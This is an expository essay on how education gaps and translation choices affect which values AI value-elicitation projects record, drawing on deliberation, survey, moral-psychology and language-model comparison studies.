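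The moral graph comes closer to what Young wanted because participants judge values through stories. But GPT-4 invents the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that users' real accounts might replace them, which would bring the method closer still.

Voting online also removes some of the cues that worry critics. Lupia and Norton, in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, argue that people in a discussion can't "unsee" one another's bodies or ignore what they imagine about one another's backgrounds. Polis voters see only text, though a badly written statement can still reveal a lack of schooling. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* makes the deeper objection that mass media give advantaged groups more influence over the ideas everyone uses to understand social life, so influence remains unequal even under the best rules of discussion.

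### Facilitation and quotas

Studies of juries give Sanders and Young some support. In *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, Siu (2017) reviews research showing that jurors with more education spoke more and were more likely to become foreperson, although they contributed only slightly more facts. To find out whether trained moderators can prevent this, Siu examined five American Deliberative Polls, with 1,474 people in 99 groups. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens receives balanced information and discusses an issue in small groups. In the four online polls, participants joined a queue to speak, and moderators could mute speakers or move others forward.

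If graduates dominated, groups should have moved towards the opinions graduates held at the start. On average, 54% of groups did so, little more than chance would produce. People who talked more had no more influence than others. Groups with more graduates gave fewer reasons for their opinions, the opposite of what critics would expect.

This is good evidence that moderation can limit domination. However, the share of groups moving towards graduates' opinions ranged from 45% to 71% across the polls, a wider range than for income, sex or race, so education may matter on some topics. Siu also helps run the Stanford centre that developed these polls. Her findings are about spoken discussion, and participants who do well in a moderated conversation might do less well if they had to type their reasons.

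Human moderators are expensive, but software can now do some of their work. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes an automated moderator that prompts shy participants and restrains abusive ones while thousands of people deliberate in small groups. In the group it describes, many people were reluctant to speak at first, but about half a dozen soon used their allotted minute regularly.

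Organisers of citizens' assemblies invite people at random, then choose among the volunteers so that the assembly matches the population on several characteristics. Climate Assembly UK and France's Citizens' Convention for Climate both matched members on education. The British organisers also matched them on concern about climate change, and AI projects could similarly match participants on attitudes to AI. A quota guarantees people with less schooling a seat, but they still need good facilitation to be heard, so quotas and facilitation work best together.

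### Starting with under-represented communities

Another reply is to consult small groups separately instead of pooling their answers with everyone else's. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, recruited 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, African Americans, Latino people and Southeast Asians. Participants first rated sample chatbot conversations and gave their reasons. They then discussed the conversations in eight moderated 90-minute sessions, each with members of one group. Each group's first session included a question about what the samples had missed, and the answers shaped the samples for its second session.

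Two researchers turned the comments into rules, keeping any rule that either of them identified. A remark that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against judging or being rude to the user. Outside experts then checked whether the rules reflected what participants had said. A single person's concern could therefore reach the final list of 38 rules, whereas on Polis it would have needed wide support.

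Bergman and colleagues compared the list with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. Rules about impartiality made up 21% of the community list, 4% of Sparrow's and none of the other two. Rules about avoiding harm made up 11% of the community list but 30% to 73% of the developers' lists. The choice of sample conversations may explain some of this, because the researchers had picked ambiguous ones about the participants' own communities. But the American public on Polis also put more weight on impartiality than Anthropic had. The two projects had very different participants and selection rules, so their agreement suggests that neither matters much for a value that most people share.

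The method is more useful for concerns that most people don't share or have never noticed. One participant in an African American session called a chatbot's explanation of unequal internet access only "partly correct" because it ignored the poorer services that states provide to Black schools. Few voters elsewhere would have thought to propose a statement about that.

STELA is still some way from a project that a community runs for itself. DeepMind's researchers chose the subject, selected the samples and wrote the rules. They required participants to be fluent in English, and they varied characteristics such as income and area of residence within groups, but not education. Keeping every concern also leaves the developer with the hardest decision, which is what rule to follow when two conflict.

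## Whether people with less schooling hold different values

A skewed record is a problem on all four views, but it changes a project's percentages only if the missing people would have answered differently. If people with little schooling held each value as often as everyone else, a project could miss half of them and still report the right percentages.

Let s be the true share of less-schooled people in the population and r their share of the record. L is the percentage of them who hold a value, and H is the percentage among everyone else. The true total is s × L + (1 − s) × H, and the recorded total has r in place of s. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

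error = (r − s) × (L − H)

Suppose the share of respondents with less schooling falls from 40% to 20%. If their support for a proposal differs from other respondents' by 10 points, overall support shifts by 2 points, which would rarely change a decision. If the gap is 40 points, overall support shifts by 8, enough to turn 54% into 46%.

An error of 2 points can still be serious for rare values. If 10% of less-schooled people hold a value that nobody else holds, its true total is 4%, but the project reports only half of that, 2%. The formula also assumes that the project correctly records the values of the people it keeps, so any recording gap among them adds to the error.

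### Offensive acts that harm nobody

Some gaps in values between people with more and less schooling are very large. For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor north-east and Porto Alegre in the richer south. In each city they chose 30 richer and 30 poorer adults aged 19 to 26, and the same numbers of children aged 10 to 12. The richer adults were university students. The poorer adults in Porto Alegre were maids, gardeners and other manual workers with an average of 7.8 years of schooling. Those in Recife attended a night school and had reached eighth grade at most, while those in Philadelphia averaged 11.5 years of schooling.

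The interviewers told short stories about acts that offend people without hurting anyone. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In another, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. In a third, a busy son breaks his promise to visit his mother's grave every week. Two more stories, for adults, involved sexual taboos. After each story, the interviewer asked whether anyone should stop or punish the person, and whether the act would still be wrong in a country where people often did it.

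| City | Stop or punish: poorer adults | Stop or punish: students | Wrong everywhere: poorer adults | Wrong everywhere: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 63% | 35% | 70% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre | 57% | 34% | 64% | 29% |
| Philadelphia | 63% | 19% | 63% | 14% |

These figures are averages over the five stories. The poorer adults did not see significantly more victims in the stories than the students did, so a different view of the facts can't explain the gap. When Haidt and colleagues kept only the answers of people who found an act both harmless and upsetting, the gap on punishment shrank to 18 or 19 points in Brazil but grew to 62 in Philadelphia. Haidt later said that responses varied much more between classes than between the two countries.

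The answers about punishment are more convincing than the answers about whether an act is wrong everywhere. For comparison, the interviewers told everyone about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him. Students and poorer adults in the same city were almost equally likely to want her stopped or punished, but the poorer adults were 20 to 33 points more likely to say the act was wrong everywhere. Part of the gap on the "wrong everywhere" question may therefore arise because students more readily accept foreign customs of any kind, or because they are more comfortable with a hypothetical question about two unnamed countries.

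The two classes also gave different kinds of reasons. In Philadelphia, students appealed to harm, rights or freedom in 59% of their explanations, compared with 16% for poorer adults. Across the three cities, poorer adults simply restated the rule ("Because it's wrong to eat your dog") in 11% to 21% of cases, compared with 4% to 6% for students. An interviewer who treats a rule as a failed first attempt to name a value will therefore have to press poorer participants more often.

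If a group's share fell from 40% to 20%, the Porto Alegre gap on punishment would change the overall figure by 4.6 points and the Philadelphia gap by 8.8. Those are probably upper estimates, because the study compared students at leading universities with people near the other end of the social scale, leaving out everyone in between, and used stories chosen as likely to provoke disagreement. Bourdieu found that French social classes differed much less on an ordinary ethical question, whether to punish children.

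### Attitudes to AI

The best evidence of small gaps comes from a survey about AI. For the first Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. YouGov set education quotas in each state and included education in the weights. Anthropic found that answers to most questions did not divide heavily by education, party or place, and that where people disagreed, they differed mostly in how strongly they felt.

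The clearest exception was job loss, which worried 64% of respondents. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried than people with a high school education or less. Halving the less-educated group's share from 40% to 20% would raise the reported level of worry by at most about 2 points, and probably by less, because the 10-point gap is between the most and least educated groups.

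Differences in how often people use AI may narrow that gap. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use it at all. Heavy users were also more likely to have been to college. Using AI therefore probably lowers educated people's worry, and the gap by education might be wider among people who use AI equally often.

The survey recorded opinions about AI, though, and people with different values can hold the same opinion. Two people may both fear job losses, one because work gives life meaning and the other because a family depends on the wage. Respondents also chose from fixed lists of 17 hopes and 20 harms, which made answering easy but left no room for concerns that Anthropic had not thought of. The survey covers only people who have internet access and have joined an online panel, and panel members with little schooling may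 resemble graduates more than other people with little schooling do. The survey is good evidence that a poll on AI policy can stay accurate despite a moderate skew by education, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of a project that asks what a chatbot should say about family duty or religion.

### What comparisons with language models add

Researchers have also given survey questions to language models to measure whose answers the models' answers most resemble. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 questions from American opinion polls and compared the results with the answers of 60 groups. Models trained only on internet text gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and less education. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback gave answers closer to those of people who were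 liberal, well educated and well paid.

The shift was modest. OpenAI's original davinci model scored 0.801 for alignment with people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 for those earning $100,000 or more. After further training, text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 and 0.708. The groups that text-davinci-003 favoured resembled OpenAI's raters, many of whom were young and had degrees, but Santurkar and colleagues could not establish that the raters had caused the change. All nine models tested are long obsolete.

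The most thorough later test found a similar result in Europe. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 people in the European Social Survey. On average, the models matched people with more education better, with a noticeable jump between master's degrees and doctorates. They also matched people with higher incomes better and religious people worse. The match was 0.0385 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for people who were comfortable on their household income than for those who found it hardest to cope, a difference of about a fifth of one step on a five-point question.

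A small average like this can hide wide gaps on a few questions. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions about gender equality and gay rights explain some of the pattern, because the models nearly always favoured equal rights or declined to answer.

These scores measure the distance between people and a model, so they give only a minimum for the distance between groups of people. If a model is 5 points further from one group than from another, the two groups are at least 5 points apart, but they could be much further apart. Equal scores are no evidence that two groups agree. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 3 is equally close to a group that always answers 1 and a group that always answers 5.

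Other tests use the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about family, religion, politics and morals. In a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, described in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025), models played survey respondents in Egypt and the United States, and did better when playing people of higher class and education. However, in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey and two other surveys to 15 models, and found that telling a model which group to imitate did not reliably bring its answers closer to that group's. Adjusting the models' answers with real survey data improved the match on average but worsened it for some groups.

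Both of those studies tested how well a model could match particular groups. The European result is better evidence of whose views a model reflects when nobody mentions a group, and it covers newer models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) warns that many claims about how well models represent the public rest on tests with few demographic groups.

Wightman and colleagues cite research by Alemán and Woods, who found that the World Values Survey's value scales can't support meaningful comparisons between countries outside the rich democracies. An education gap in Egypt may therefore not mean the same thing as a gap of the same size in Sweden.

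### Whether the choice of raters changes a model

Even a real difference in values might disappear when a model is trained. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by training models on ratings from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, and each person rated five chatbot answers on gender-related subjects for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

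The groups rated the answers differently, though the differences are smaller than the headline figures make them seem. Ali and colleagues report that men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If half of women rated an answer as toxic, about 45% of men would. Similarly, if half of White raters found an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of Black raters would.

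The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. Another AI model scored the results from 0 to 1. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. So the choice of raters affects the finished model, but these figures compare training entirely on one group with training entirely on another. If the effect grows in proportion to a group's share of the ratings, changing that share by 20 percentage points would change the score by only about 0.01.

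Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untrained copy of the model, while keeping only the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158. The 0.084 difference is more than twice the effect of exchanging men for women, which supports the view that the method of combining ratings can matter more than the mix of participants.

Ali and colleagues did not compare raters by education, so their results can't show how much schooling matters. They also removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving uniform answers. Those checks presumably excluded many careless people, but may also have excluded some who struggled with the reading.

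### Schooling, and what goes with it

People with little schooling often differ from graduates in income, age, religion and region as well, and any of these could produce a gap in values. In a hypothetical country, 70% of religious people and 30% of everyone else hold a certain value, whatever their education. If 75% of less-schooled people and 25% of graduates are religious, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second will hold the value, a 20-point gap even though schooling has no effect on it.

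A project that loses less-schooled people in this country also loses religious people, so its total moves by the full 20-point gap times the change in the share of less-schooled people, whatever causes the gap. Researchers who control for religion would find no gap and might wrongly conclude that the skew was harmless. The cause does matter when they choose a remedy, because weighting by religion would correct the total here even if nobody had recorded education. It also matters when they apply the result elsewhere, because the gap would vanish in a country where graduates are as religious as everyone else.

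All the adults in Haidt and colleagues' samples were young, so age can't account for the gaps. In Philadelphia, the poorer adults were all Black and mostly Baptist, while the students were all White and evenly split between Jews, Protestants and Catholics, so race and religion could explain much of the largest gap. But in Porto Alegre, everyone was White and nearly everyone Catholic, and the classes still differed by 23 points on punishment.

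Poorer children were more likely than richer ones to want the person stopped or punished, by 12 points in Recife and 16 in Porto Alegre. Years of schooling can hardly explain this gap, because the children were all about 11 and had presumably spent a similar number of years at school. The richer children went to private schools, and their parents probably had more education and money, so family background, the type of school or both may be responsible. The gap between adults may also have begun long before any of them went to university.

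The European comparison doesn't separate these influences either. Wightman and colleagues looked at one characteristic at a time, so doctorate holders may match the models better partly because they are richer or less religious. Not every form of disadvantage goes with a poorer match. People living on farms or in the countryside matched the models better than residents of big cities, and people who spent the least time online also matched them relatively well.

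### Differences within each group

Even when two groups differ widely on average, people within each group can still disagree often. In Porto Alegre, an average of 57% of poorer adults and 34% of students said yes to the punishment question. On a single question with that split, two randomly chosen poorer adults would agree 51% of the time, and a poorer adult and a student would agree 48% of the time. Knowing people's class would help predict a group's average answer, but would be little help in predicting an individual's.

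Ali and colleagues found similar variety among their raters. Within each group they compared, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so women disagreed a great deal with other women, and conservatives with other conservatives. In Europe, a person's country and 15 social characteristics explained only 28% to 43% of the differences in how closely individuals matched a model. Some of the rest is random variation in people's answers, but much of it probably reflects real differences between people from the same country with similar social characteristics.

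A project therefore can't make up for a group's absence by inviting a few members to speak for the rest. Even 30 members chosen at random would give a margin of error of about 18 points on a yes-or-no question. A sample that size is large enough to detect the gap in Philadelphia, but far too small to detect a 10-point gap like the one over job loss.

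## Whether language changes the values people report

A difference in reported values between two groups is harder to interpret when they answered in different languages. The translation may have changed the question, or people may have judged a problem differently because they read it in a second language learned at school. People in different cultures may also use a rating scale differently even when they hold the same values. Researchers need to know which of these happened, because even a perfect translation won't correct a habit of choosing the middle of the scale or help someone who still has to answer in a second language.

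### Who counts as "most people"

Survey researchers have long measured trust by asking whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one needs to be very careful. Translators can easily alter this question. University of Michigan's *Examples of Common Causes of Mistranslation* includes a faulty version in which the second half warns about "strangers". The English wording also covers acquaintances, so people who read the faulty version were asked a different question.

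Even a faithfully translated question may be understood differently in different countries. In *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011) used the World Values Survey to find out whom respondents had in mind. The survey also asked how much respondents trusted people close to them, such as family, and outsiders, such as foreigners. If the people in a country who trust "most people" are mainly those who trust outsiders, the phrase probably refers to outsiders there. This was true in 41 of 51 countries. Respondents imagined a much narrower circle of people in Confucian countries and a wider one in rich countries. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, some countries moved a long way up or down the trust ranking.

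Pew Research Center reported in December 2025 that people in countries with higher incomes per head are more likely to say that most people can be trusted. If respondents in rich countries also take "most people" to include a wider range of people, the real gap between rich and poor countries in trust towards strangers is probably larger than the gap in the raw answers.

The "strangers" version might be the better question. Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?*, asked Americans to explain their answers and found that questions mentioning strangers came closest to measuring general trust in others. But every country would have to switch at once, because a translator who improves the question in only one language makes the answers harder to compare with those in other languages.

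Researchers can also check directly how respondents interpret a question. *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions* asked respondents a trust question and then asked them to report in their own words who had come to mind. A value elicitation project could do the same with "family", "respect" or "community".

### Ninety-nine percent for army rule

Some translation errors are much larger. The sociologist Charles Kurzman, writing for Good Authority, looked for countries where support for army rule in the World Values Survey was extremely high or had changed very quickly, then compared the wording of the local questionnaires.

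| Country | Earlier question, in English | Support | Later question, in English | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | The role of the military | 99% | Unknown, probably corrected | About 33% |
| Iran | Strong government | About 83% | Military government | About 33% |
| Albania | Having military rules | About 83% | Having a military regime | About 13% |
| Indonesia | Having clear rules on the armed forces | 96% | Having rules on the armed forces | 95% |

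Only a few years separated the two questions in each country. Of the four countries, support stayed high only in Indonesia, where the translators never corrected the error.

A case from Peru is closer to value elicitation because both translations of "unselfishness" were reasonable names for caring about others. Respondents chose the qualities that children should learn at home. In 1996, the questionnaire described unselfishness as thinking of others, or altruism, and 16% chose it. Five years later, the questionnaire used "solidaridad" (solidarity), and 50% chose it. Some Peruvians may have changed their minds, but it is very unlikely that a third of the country did. A project that had used only one of these translations would have reported very different Peruvian values depending on which it used.

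### What back-translation and team translation catch

In back-translation, one person translates the questionnaire and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates the result back. Researchers then compare the two versions in the original language. The method appeals to them because they can check a translation without knowing the language it's in. In *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, Brislin tested ways of judging equivalence with 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam who worked in ten languages.

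Back-translation, which checks a translated questionnaire by translating it back into the original language, can miss errors. Walde and Völlm (2023), in *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation*, describe a European survey in which "care services" had to cover both childcare and long-term care. The German translator wrote "Pflegedienste", and the back-translator returned "care services", so the check didn't reveal the error. But "Pflegedienste" look after people who are ill or old, not healthy children. Behr, in *Assessing the use of back translation*, compared the back-translation checks in the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey with checks by native speakers who read the translations themselves. Back-translation found some problems, but it raised many false alarms and missed many other problems. Different people comparing the same two texts also didn't flag the same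 faults.

Large surveys increasingly use a team translation method called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). At least two translators work separately, then compare their drafts with a reviewer and survey experts. An adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements and approves a version for testing. Members of the target population try it out, and the team revises it and records the reasons for its decisions. The work requires knowledge of both languages, the subject and how questionnaires work, which one person rarely has.

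| Problem | Back-translation | TRAPD |
|---|---|---|
| "Strangers" in place of "people" | Likely to reveal it | Likely to reveal it in review |
| "Pflegedienste" for all care services | Missed it | Likely to reveal it in review |
| Readers take "most people" to mean neighbours | Can't reveal it | Can reveal it if testers ask whom people had in mind |

The pretest matters most for people with little schooling. Walde and Völlm translated a questionnaire into German for patients in secure psychiatric hospitals, many of whom had little education. One of the four translators was a pharmacist with no background in psychiatry, included to keep the language close to everyday speech. They tested the translation in two rounds on 17 patients, chosen to cover a wide range of intellectual ability. The first round showed that the wording needed changes, even though all four translators knew both countries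 well.

TRAPD is hard for small projects to carry out. *Translating best practice into real practice* describes its use for a sexual health survey in four Asian languages. The team found errors using TRAPD, but couldn't pay reviewers and had trouble recruiting enough of them. They also acknowledge that there is still little evidence on how much TRAPD improves the final questionnaire. The case against relying on back-translation alone is stronger than the case for any particular replacement.

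Smaller language groups often get no translated questionnaire. The European Social Survey, Afrobarometer and Asian Barometer require one for each language group likely to make up at least 5% of the sample, according to *Overview*, a guide to survey translation (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016). A group of 40 people in a sample of 1,000 would fall below that line. Interviewers may then translate as they go, and Innovations for Poverty Action warns in *Survey Translation and Back Translation* that each of them in effect becomes a separate translator. Those 40 people might answer ten slightly different versions of the same question, with no record of the wording.

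### Machine translation

Machine translation can put a questionnaire into 70 languages in minutes, so AI projects have an obvious reason to use it. In *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties*, Tsai, Lechner and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on people's answers instead of just judging the text. Sixteen professional translators and 16 social scientists translated an English questionnaire into German. Some started from scratch, and others corrected a machine's draft (post-editing). About 250 people then answered each of the 32 versions.

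Average answers varied between versions, sometimes substantially. Chance explains part of this, because with 250 randomly assigned people per version, even two identical translations could easily differ by up to 0.18 standard deviations. But versions made by editing a machine translation varied less and came closer to the official translation than versions written from scratch. Social scientists who worked from scratch were the most likely to produce unusual results. Starting from a machine translation seems to have helped inexperienced translators avoid odd choices.

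Post-editing also meant that a machine error the editors overlooked biased the answers to several versions in the same direction. Errors that translators make independently partly cancel out, or at least become visible when they compare drafts, but a shared machine error does not. A team that gives the same machine draft to two translators therefore loses some of the benefit of having two.

Sorato and Zavala-Rojas (2025), in *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation*, compared translations by GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, with ones a human team had produced by the TRAPD method. They chose 26 questions they expected to be difficult. Five German-speaking specialists, who didn't know which version was which, generally preferred the human translations but rated the model's higher on five questions. All five specialists preferred the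 human version on only five others.

The model's translation errors were mostly where surveys need precision. It left out feminine forms of job titles, and it translated "extremely" as "extrem", which Germans often use for something radical or excessive. Scale labels can shift every answer. If the top of the scale is "extremely important" in one language and only "very important" in another, more people will choose the top option in the second language. Including past survey questions and their translations in the prompt improved the model's output more than any other instruction the researchers tried.

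Today's models would probably avoid many of these errors, at least between English and German. They can still choose words that are correct but too formal. In *Using AI in Forward Backward Translation of Questionnaires*, which translated health questionnaires into Polish, people replaced the AI's "nieco" ("somewhat") with the more everyday "trochę". A graduate would understand either word, so a test on graduates wouldn't show that the change was needed.

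AI researchers often use a simpler process than TRAPD. *RealityTest* (2026), a survey on how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, used a model to translate its questions and then to translate the results back without access to the original. A team member read each back-translation, and a fluent author also reviewed a preliminary French version. This is quick and better than no check, but a model is at least as likely as a person to turn "Pflegedienste" back into "care services". A few native speakers per language, including some with little schooling, would find problems that repeated back-translation would miss.

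### Moral dilemmas in a foreign language

*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known evidence that people answer differently in a second language. The study used two versions of a dilemma in which a runaway train is about to kill five people. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man onto the track, which kills him. In the switch version, pulling a lever sends the train onto another track, where it kills one person.

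In the first experiment, 317 people in the United States, South Korea, France and Israel read the footbridge version. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read it in their native language or in one they had learned later, usually in their teens. In the second experiment, 725 students read both dilemmas. Of these, 397 were native Spanish speakers who knew English and 328 were native English speakers who knew Spanish.

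| Dilemma | Would sacrifice one person: native language | Would sacrifice one person: foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, first experiment | 20% | 33% |
| Footbridge, second experiment | 18% | 44% |
| Switch, second experiment | 81% | 80% |

Costa and colleagues think using a foreign language dulls people's emotional reaction to pushing the man, which leads them to give more weight to the number of lives saved. The switch dilemma is less upsetting, which would explain why language made no difference there.

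A duller explanation is that people who half understood the text answered at random, which would push a low percentage up towards 50%. The switch results allow a test of this. Suppose a share q of the foreign-language group tossed a coin and the rest answered as they would have in their own language. To raise the footbridge figure from 18% to 44%, q would have to satisfy:

0.18 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q = 0.44

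This gives a q of about 0.81. If 81% of the group had answered at random, only about 56% would have pulled the lever in the switch dilemma. The actual figure was 80%, so random answers can't explain much of the effect.

The culture associated with a particular language cannot explain why people answer the footbridge dilemma differently in a foreign language. The dilemma asks whether they would push a man to his death to save five others. Among native Spanish speakers, 19% would push him when reading in Spanish and 47% when reading in English. Among native English speakers, the figures were 18% in English and 40% in Spanish. Reading in a foreign language made both groups more willing to push, whether that language was English or Spanish.

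The size of the effect is less certain. In the second experiment, everyone in a classroom used the same language, so any difference between classes could be mistaken for an effect of language. On a short test of logical reasoning, 60% of the foreign-language group solved at least one problem, compared with 47% of the native-language group. Costa and colleagues take this as evidence that the foreign-language group understood the text, but it might also mean that stronger classes happened to get the foreign language. The first experiment assigned people individually, so its smaller estimate of 13 points is more reliable.

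Later studies support the effect but disagree on how to explain it. Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people were still more willing, on average, to sacrifice one person when using a foreign language. Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Thinking More or Feeling Less?*, used dilemmas that measure concern for rules and concern for outcomes separately. They found that a foreign language weakened concern for rules, such as the ban on killing, without strengthening concern for outcomes. Muda, Niszczota and colleagues (2018), in *Reading dilemmas in a foreign language reduces both deontological and utilitarian response tendencies*, found that a foreign language weakened both. On either account, reading in a foreign language weakens some moral concerns rather than simply making people more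 rational.

### Assigning bilingual people a language

Language could affect an answer through emotional distance, or by bringing to mind the people with whom one speaks it. Comparing Spanish and English interviews in the United States can't show whether language has these effects, because people who choose Spanish differ from people who choose English in age, schooling and time in the country. Researchers need to randomly assign bilingual participants to a language.

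In *Language Influences Public Attitudes toward Gender Equality*, Pérez and Tavits (2019) randomly assigned people in Estonia who spoke both Estonian and Russian to be interviewed in one of the two languages. Those interviewed in Estonian, which lacks the grammatical gender that Russian has, expressed more support for gender equality. Pérez and Tavits attribute this to the grammar, since using gendered nouns and verbs keeps drawing people's attention to the difference between men and women. But the two languages are also associated with different communities and media, and a study of one pair of languages can't fully separate the effect of grammar from those associations. Whichever explanation is right, the effect matters to anyone collecting values, because the interview language changed the answers people gave.

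English questionnaires seem to make countries look more alike. In *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, Harzing (2005) gave half the students in each of many countries a questionnaire in English and the other half the same questions in their native language. The differences between countries were considerably smaller in English. This is worrying for anyone who recruits worldwide to capture a diversity of values.

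Comparing answers across languages is difficult because the translation of the questionnaire may itself affect the answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows one way to check for this, using AI models that answered a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. The models' answers differed between languages, and most of the differences remained when the researchers replaced the official translations with independent machine translations, although some individual results changed. These results aren't evidence of how people respond, but the same design would work with bilingual participants. If a difference appears with two independent translations, a single badly chosen word probably didn't cause it.

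### What an English requirement does to the answers

An English-reading requirement like OpenAI's keeps some people out, and it may also lead many of those who take part to give different answers than they would in their own language.

Suppose 20% of people in an English-speaking country and 10% in another country would push the man when asked in their native language. If everyone reads the dilemma in English and the second group shifts by 13 points, as in Costa and colleagues' first experiment, the results will be 20% and 23%. People in the second country would wrongly appear more willing to push than people in the first. Better recruitment and weighting would not fix this error, because everyone in the second country has shifted in the same direction.

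The shift also depends on how well people know the language. In the second experiment, it was 20 points among students who rated their foreign-language skill above average and 32 points among the rest. All the students had at least moderate ability, and people with less schooling have usually had less practice in English. Those who barely pass an English requirement may therefore give the answers that differ most from those they would give in their native language.

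Most prompts in a chatbot study are less dramatic than a dilemma about killing someone, and the switch dilemma shows that language sometimes makes no difference to people's answers. Language probably doesn't affect how people judge a response to a recipe request. It is more likely to matter for questions about abortion, a dying parent or an insult to one's religion, and these are the questions on which developers most want to know people's values. OpenAI let participants explain their rankings in their own language, which makes writing easier, but they had already read and judged the answers in English.

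People may sometimes give more considered answers in a foreign language. A project that wants considered answers can give everyone time to think, instead of relying on English to create emotional distance only for people born outside English-speaking countries.

### Extreme and middle answers

Even when people answer a well-translated questionnaire in their own language, they may use the scale differently from people in other countries. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than North American students did, and that Americans were the most likely to choose the ends. The differences were small and did not change the study's conclusions about how the countries' averages compared. They could still matter to a project that reports how many people "strongly agree",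 because that figure counts only answers at one end of the scale.

Behr et al. (2016) point out in *Measurement Instruments in Cross National Surveys* that cultures also differ in how much people tend to give the answers they think others approve of. Schwartz's adjustment, which subtracts each person's average rating, doesn't correct for a habit of choosing extreme ratings. Someone who rates two values 1 and 5 has the same average as someone who rates them 2 and 4, so after subtraction the first person's preference still looks twice as strong. Dividing by the spread of each person's answers would make the two preferences look equal, even if the first person's really was stronger.

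### Testing whether a question works the same way everywhere

Researchers can check for such problems by testing for measurement invariance. They use the equation that Steinmetz and colleagues applied to groups with different amounts of schooling:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

Suppose two groups hold a value at the same strength, 3, and the loading is 1 in both. The intercept is 0 in the first group, so the average answer is 3.0. It is 0.5 in the second, perhaps because the translator chose a warmer word, so the average answer is 3.5, and the half-point difference comes entirely from the question.

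Researchers usually test for three levels of invariance, and each level allows more kinds of comparison:

- **Configural invariance** means that the same questions go together in every group. If they don't, researchers shouldn't compare the results at all.
- **Metric invariance** means that the loadings are equal as well. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether older people value tradition more in both countries. With a loading of 1 in one group and 0.5 in the other, the same difference in values would look half as large in the second.
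- **Scalar invariance** means that the intercepts are also equal. Only then can researchers safely compare averages, which is what most people want to do with survey results.

To run the test, researchers fit a statistical model that lets the groups differ, then force the loadings and later the intercepts to be equal. If either step makes the model fit the data much worse, the groups probably differ on the values that step made equal.

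The test misses some cases. In this example, three questions measure the same value, which is 3 in both groups, and all the loadings are 1.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Group B, one question shifted | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Group B, all questions shifted | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the second row, one question stands out from the others, so the test can detect it. A poor translation of one question usually produces this pattern. In the third row, the questions agree perfectly, and the model estimates Group B's value as 3.5. A general habit of giving high ratings produces this second pattern, so a questionnaire can pass the strictest level of the test while its averages are still wrong.

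### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Alemán and Woods (2016) doubt value comparisons outside the rich democracies because of the invariance tests they report in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*. They tested the indices that researchers most often use to compare countries' values, including Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values, which combines 12 questions on subjects such as gender equality, divorce and people's say in public decisions.

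Welzel and Inglehart (2016) replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that an invariance test was the wrong way to judge their index. Such a test assumes that the answers all reflect one underlying value, so they should rise and fall together in every country. Welzel and Inglehart see their index as a sum of separate components, much as a measure of wealth adds savings to property whether or not the same people have both. They judge it by whether country averages correlate with what their theory predicts, such as democratic institutions, and they do.

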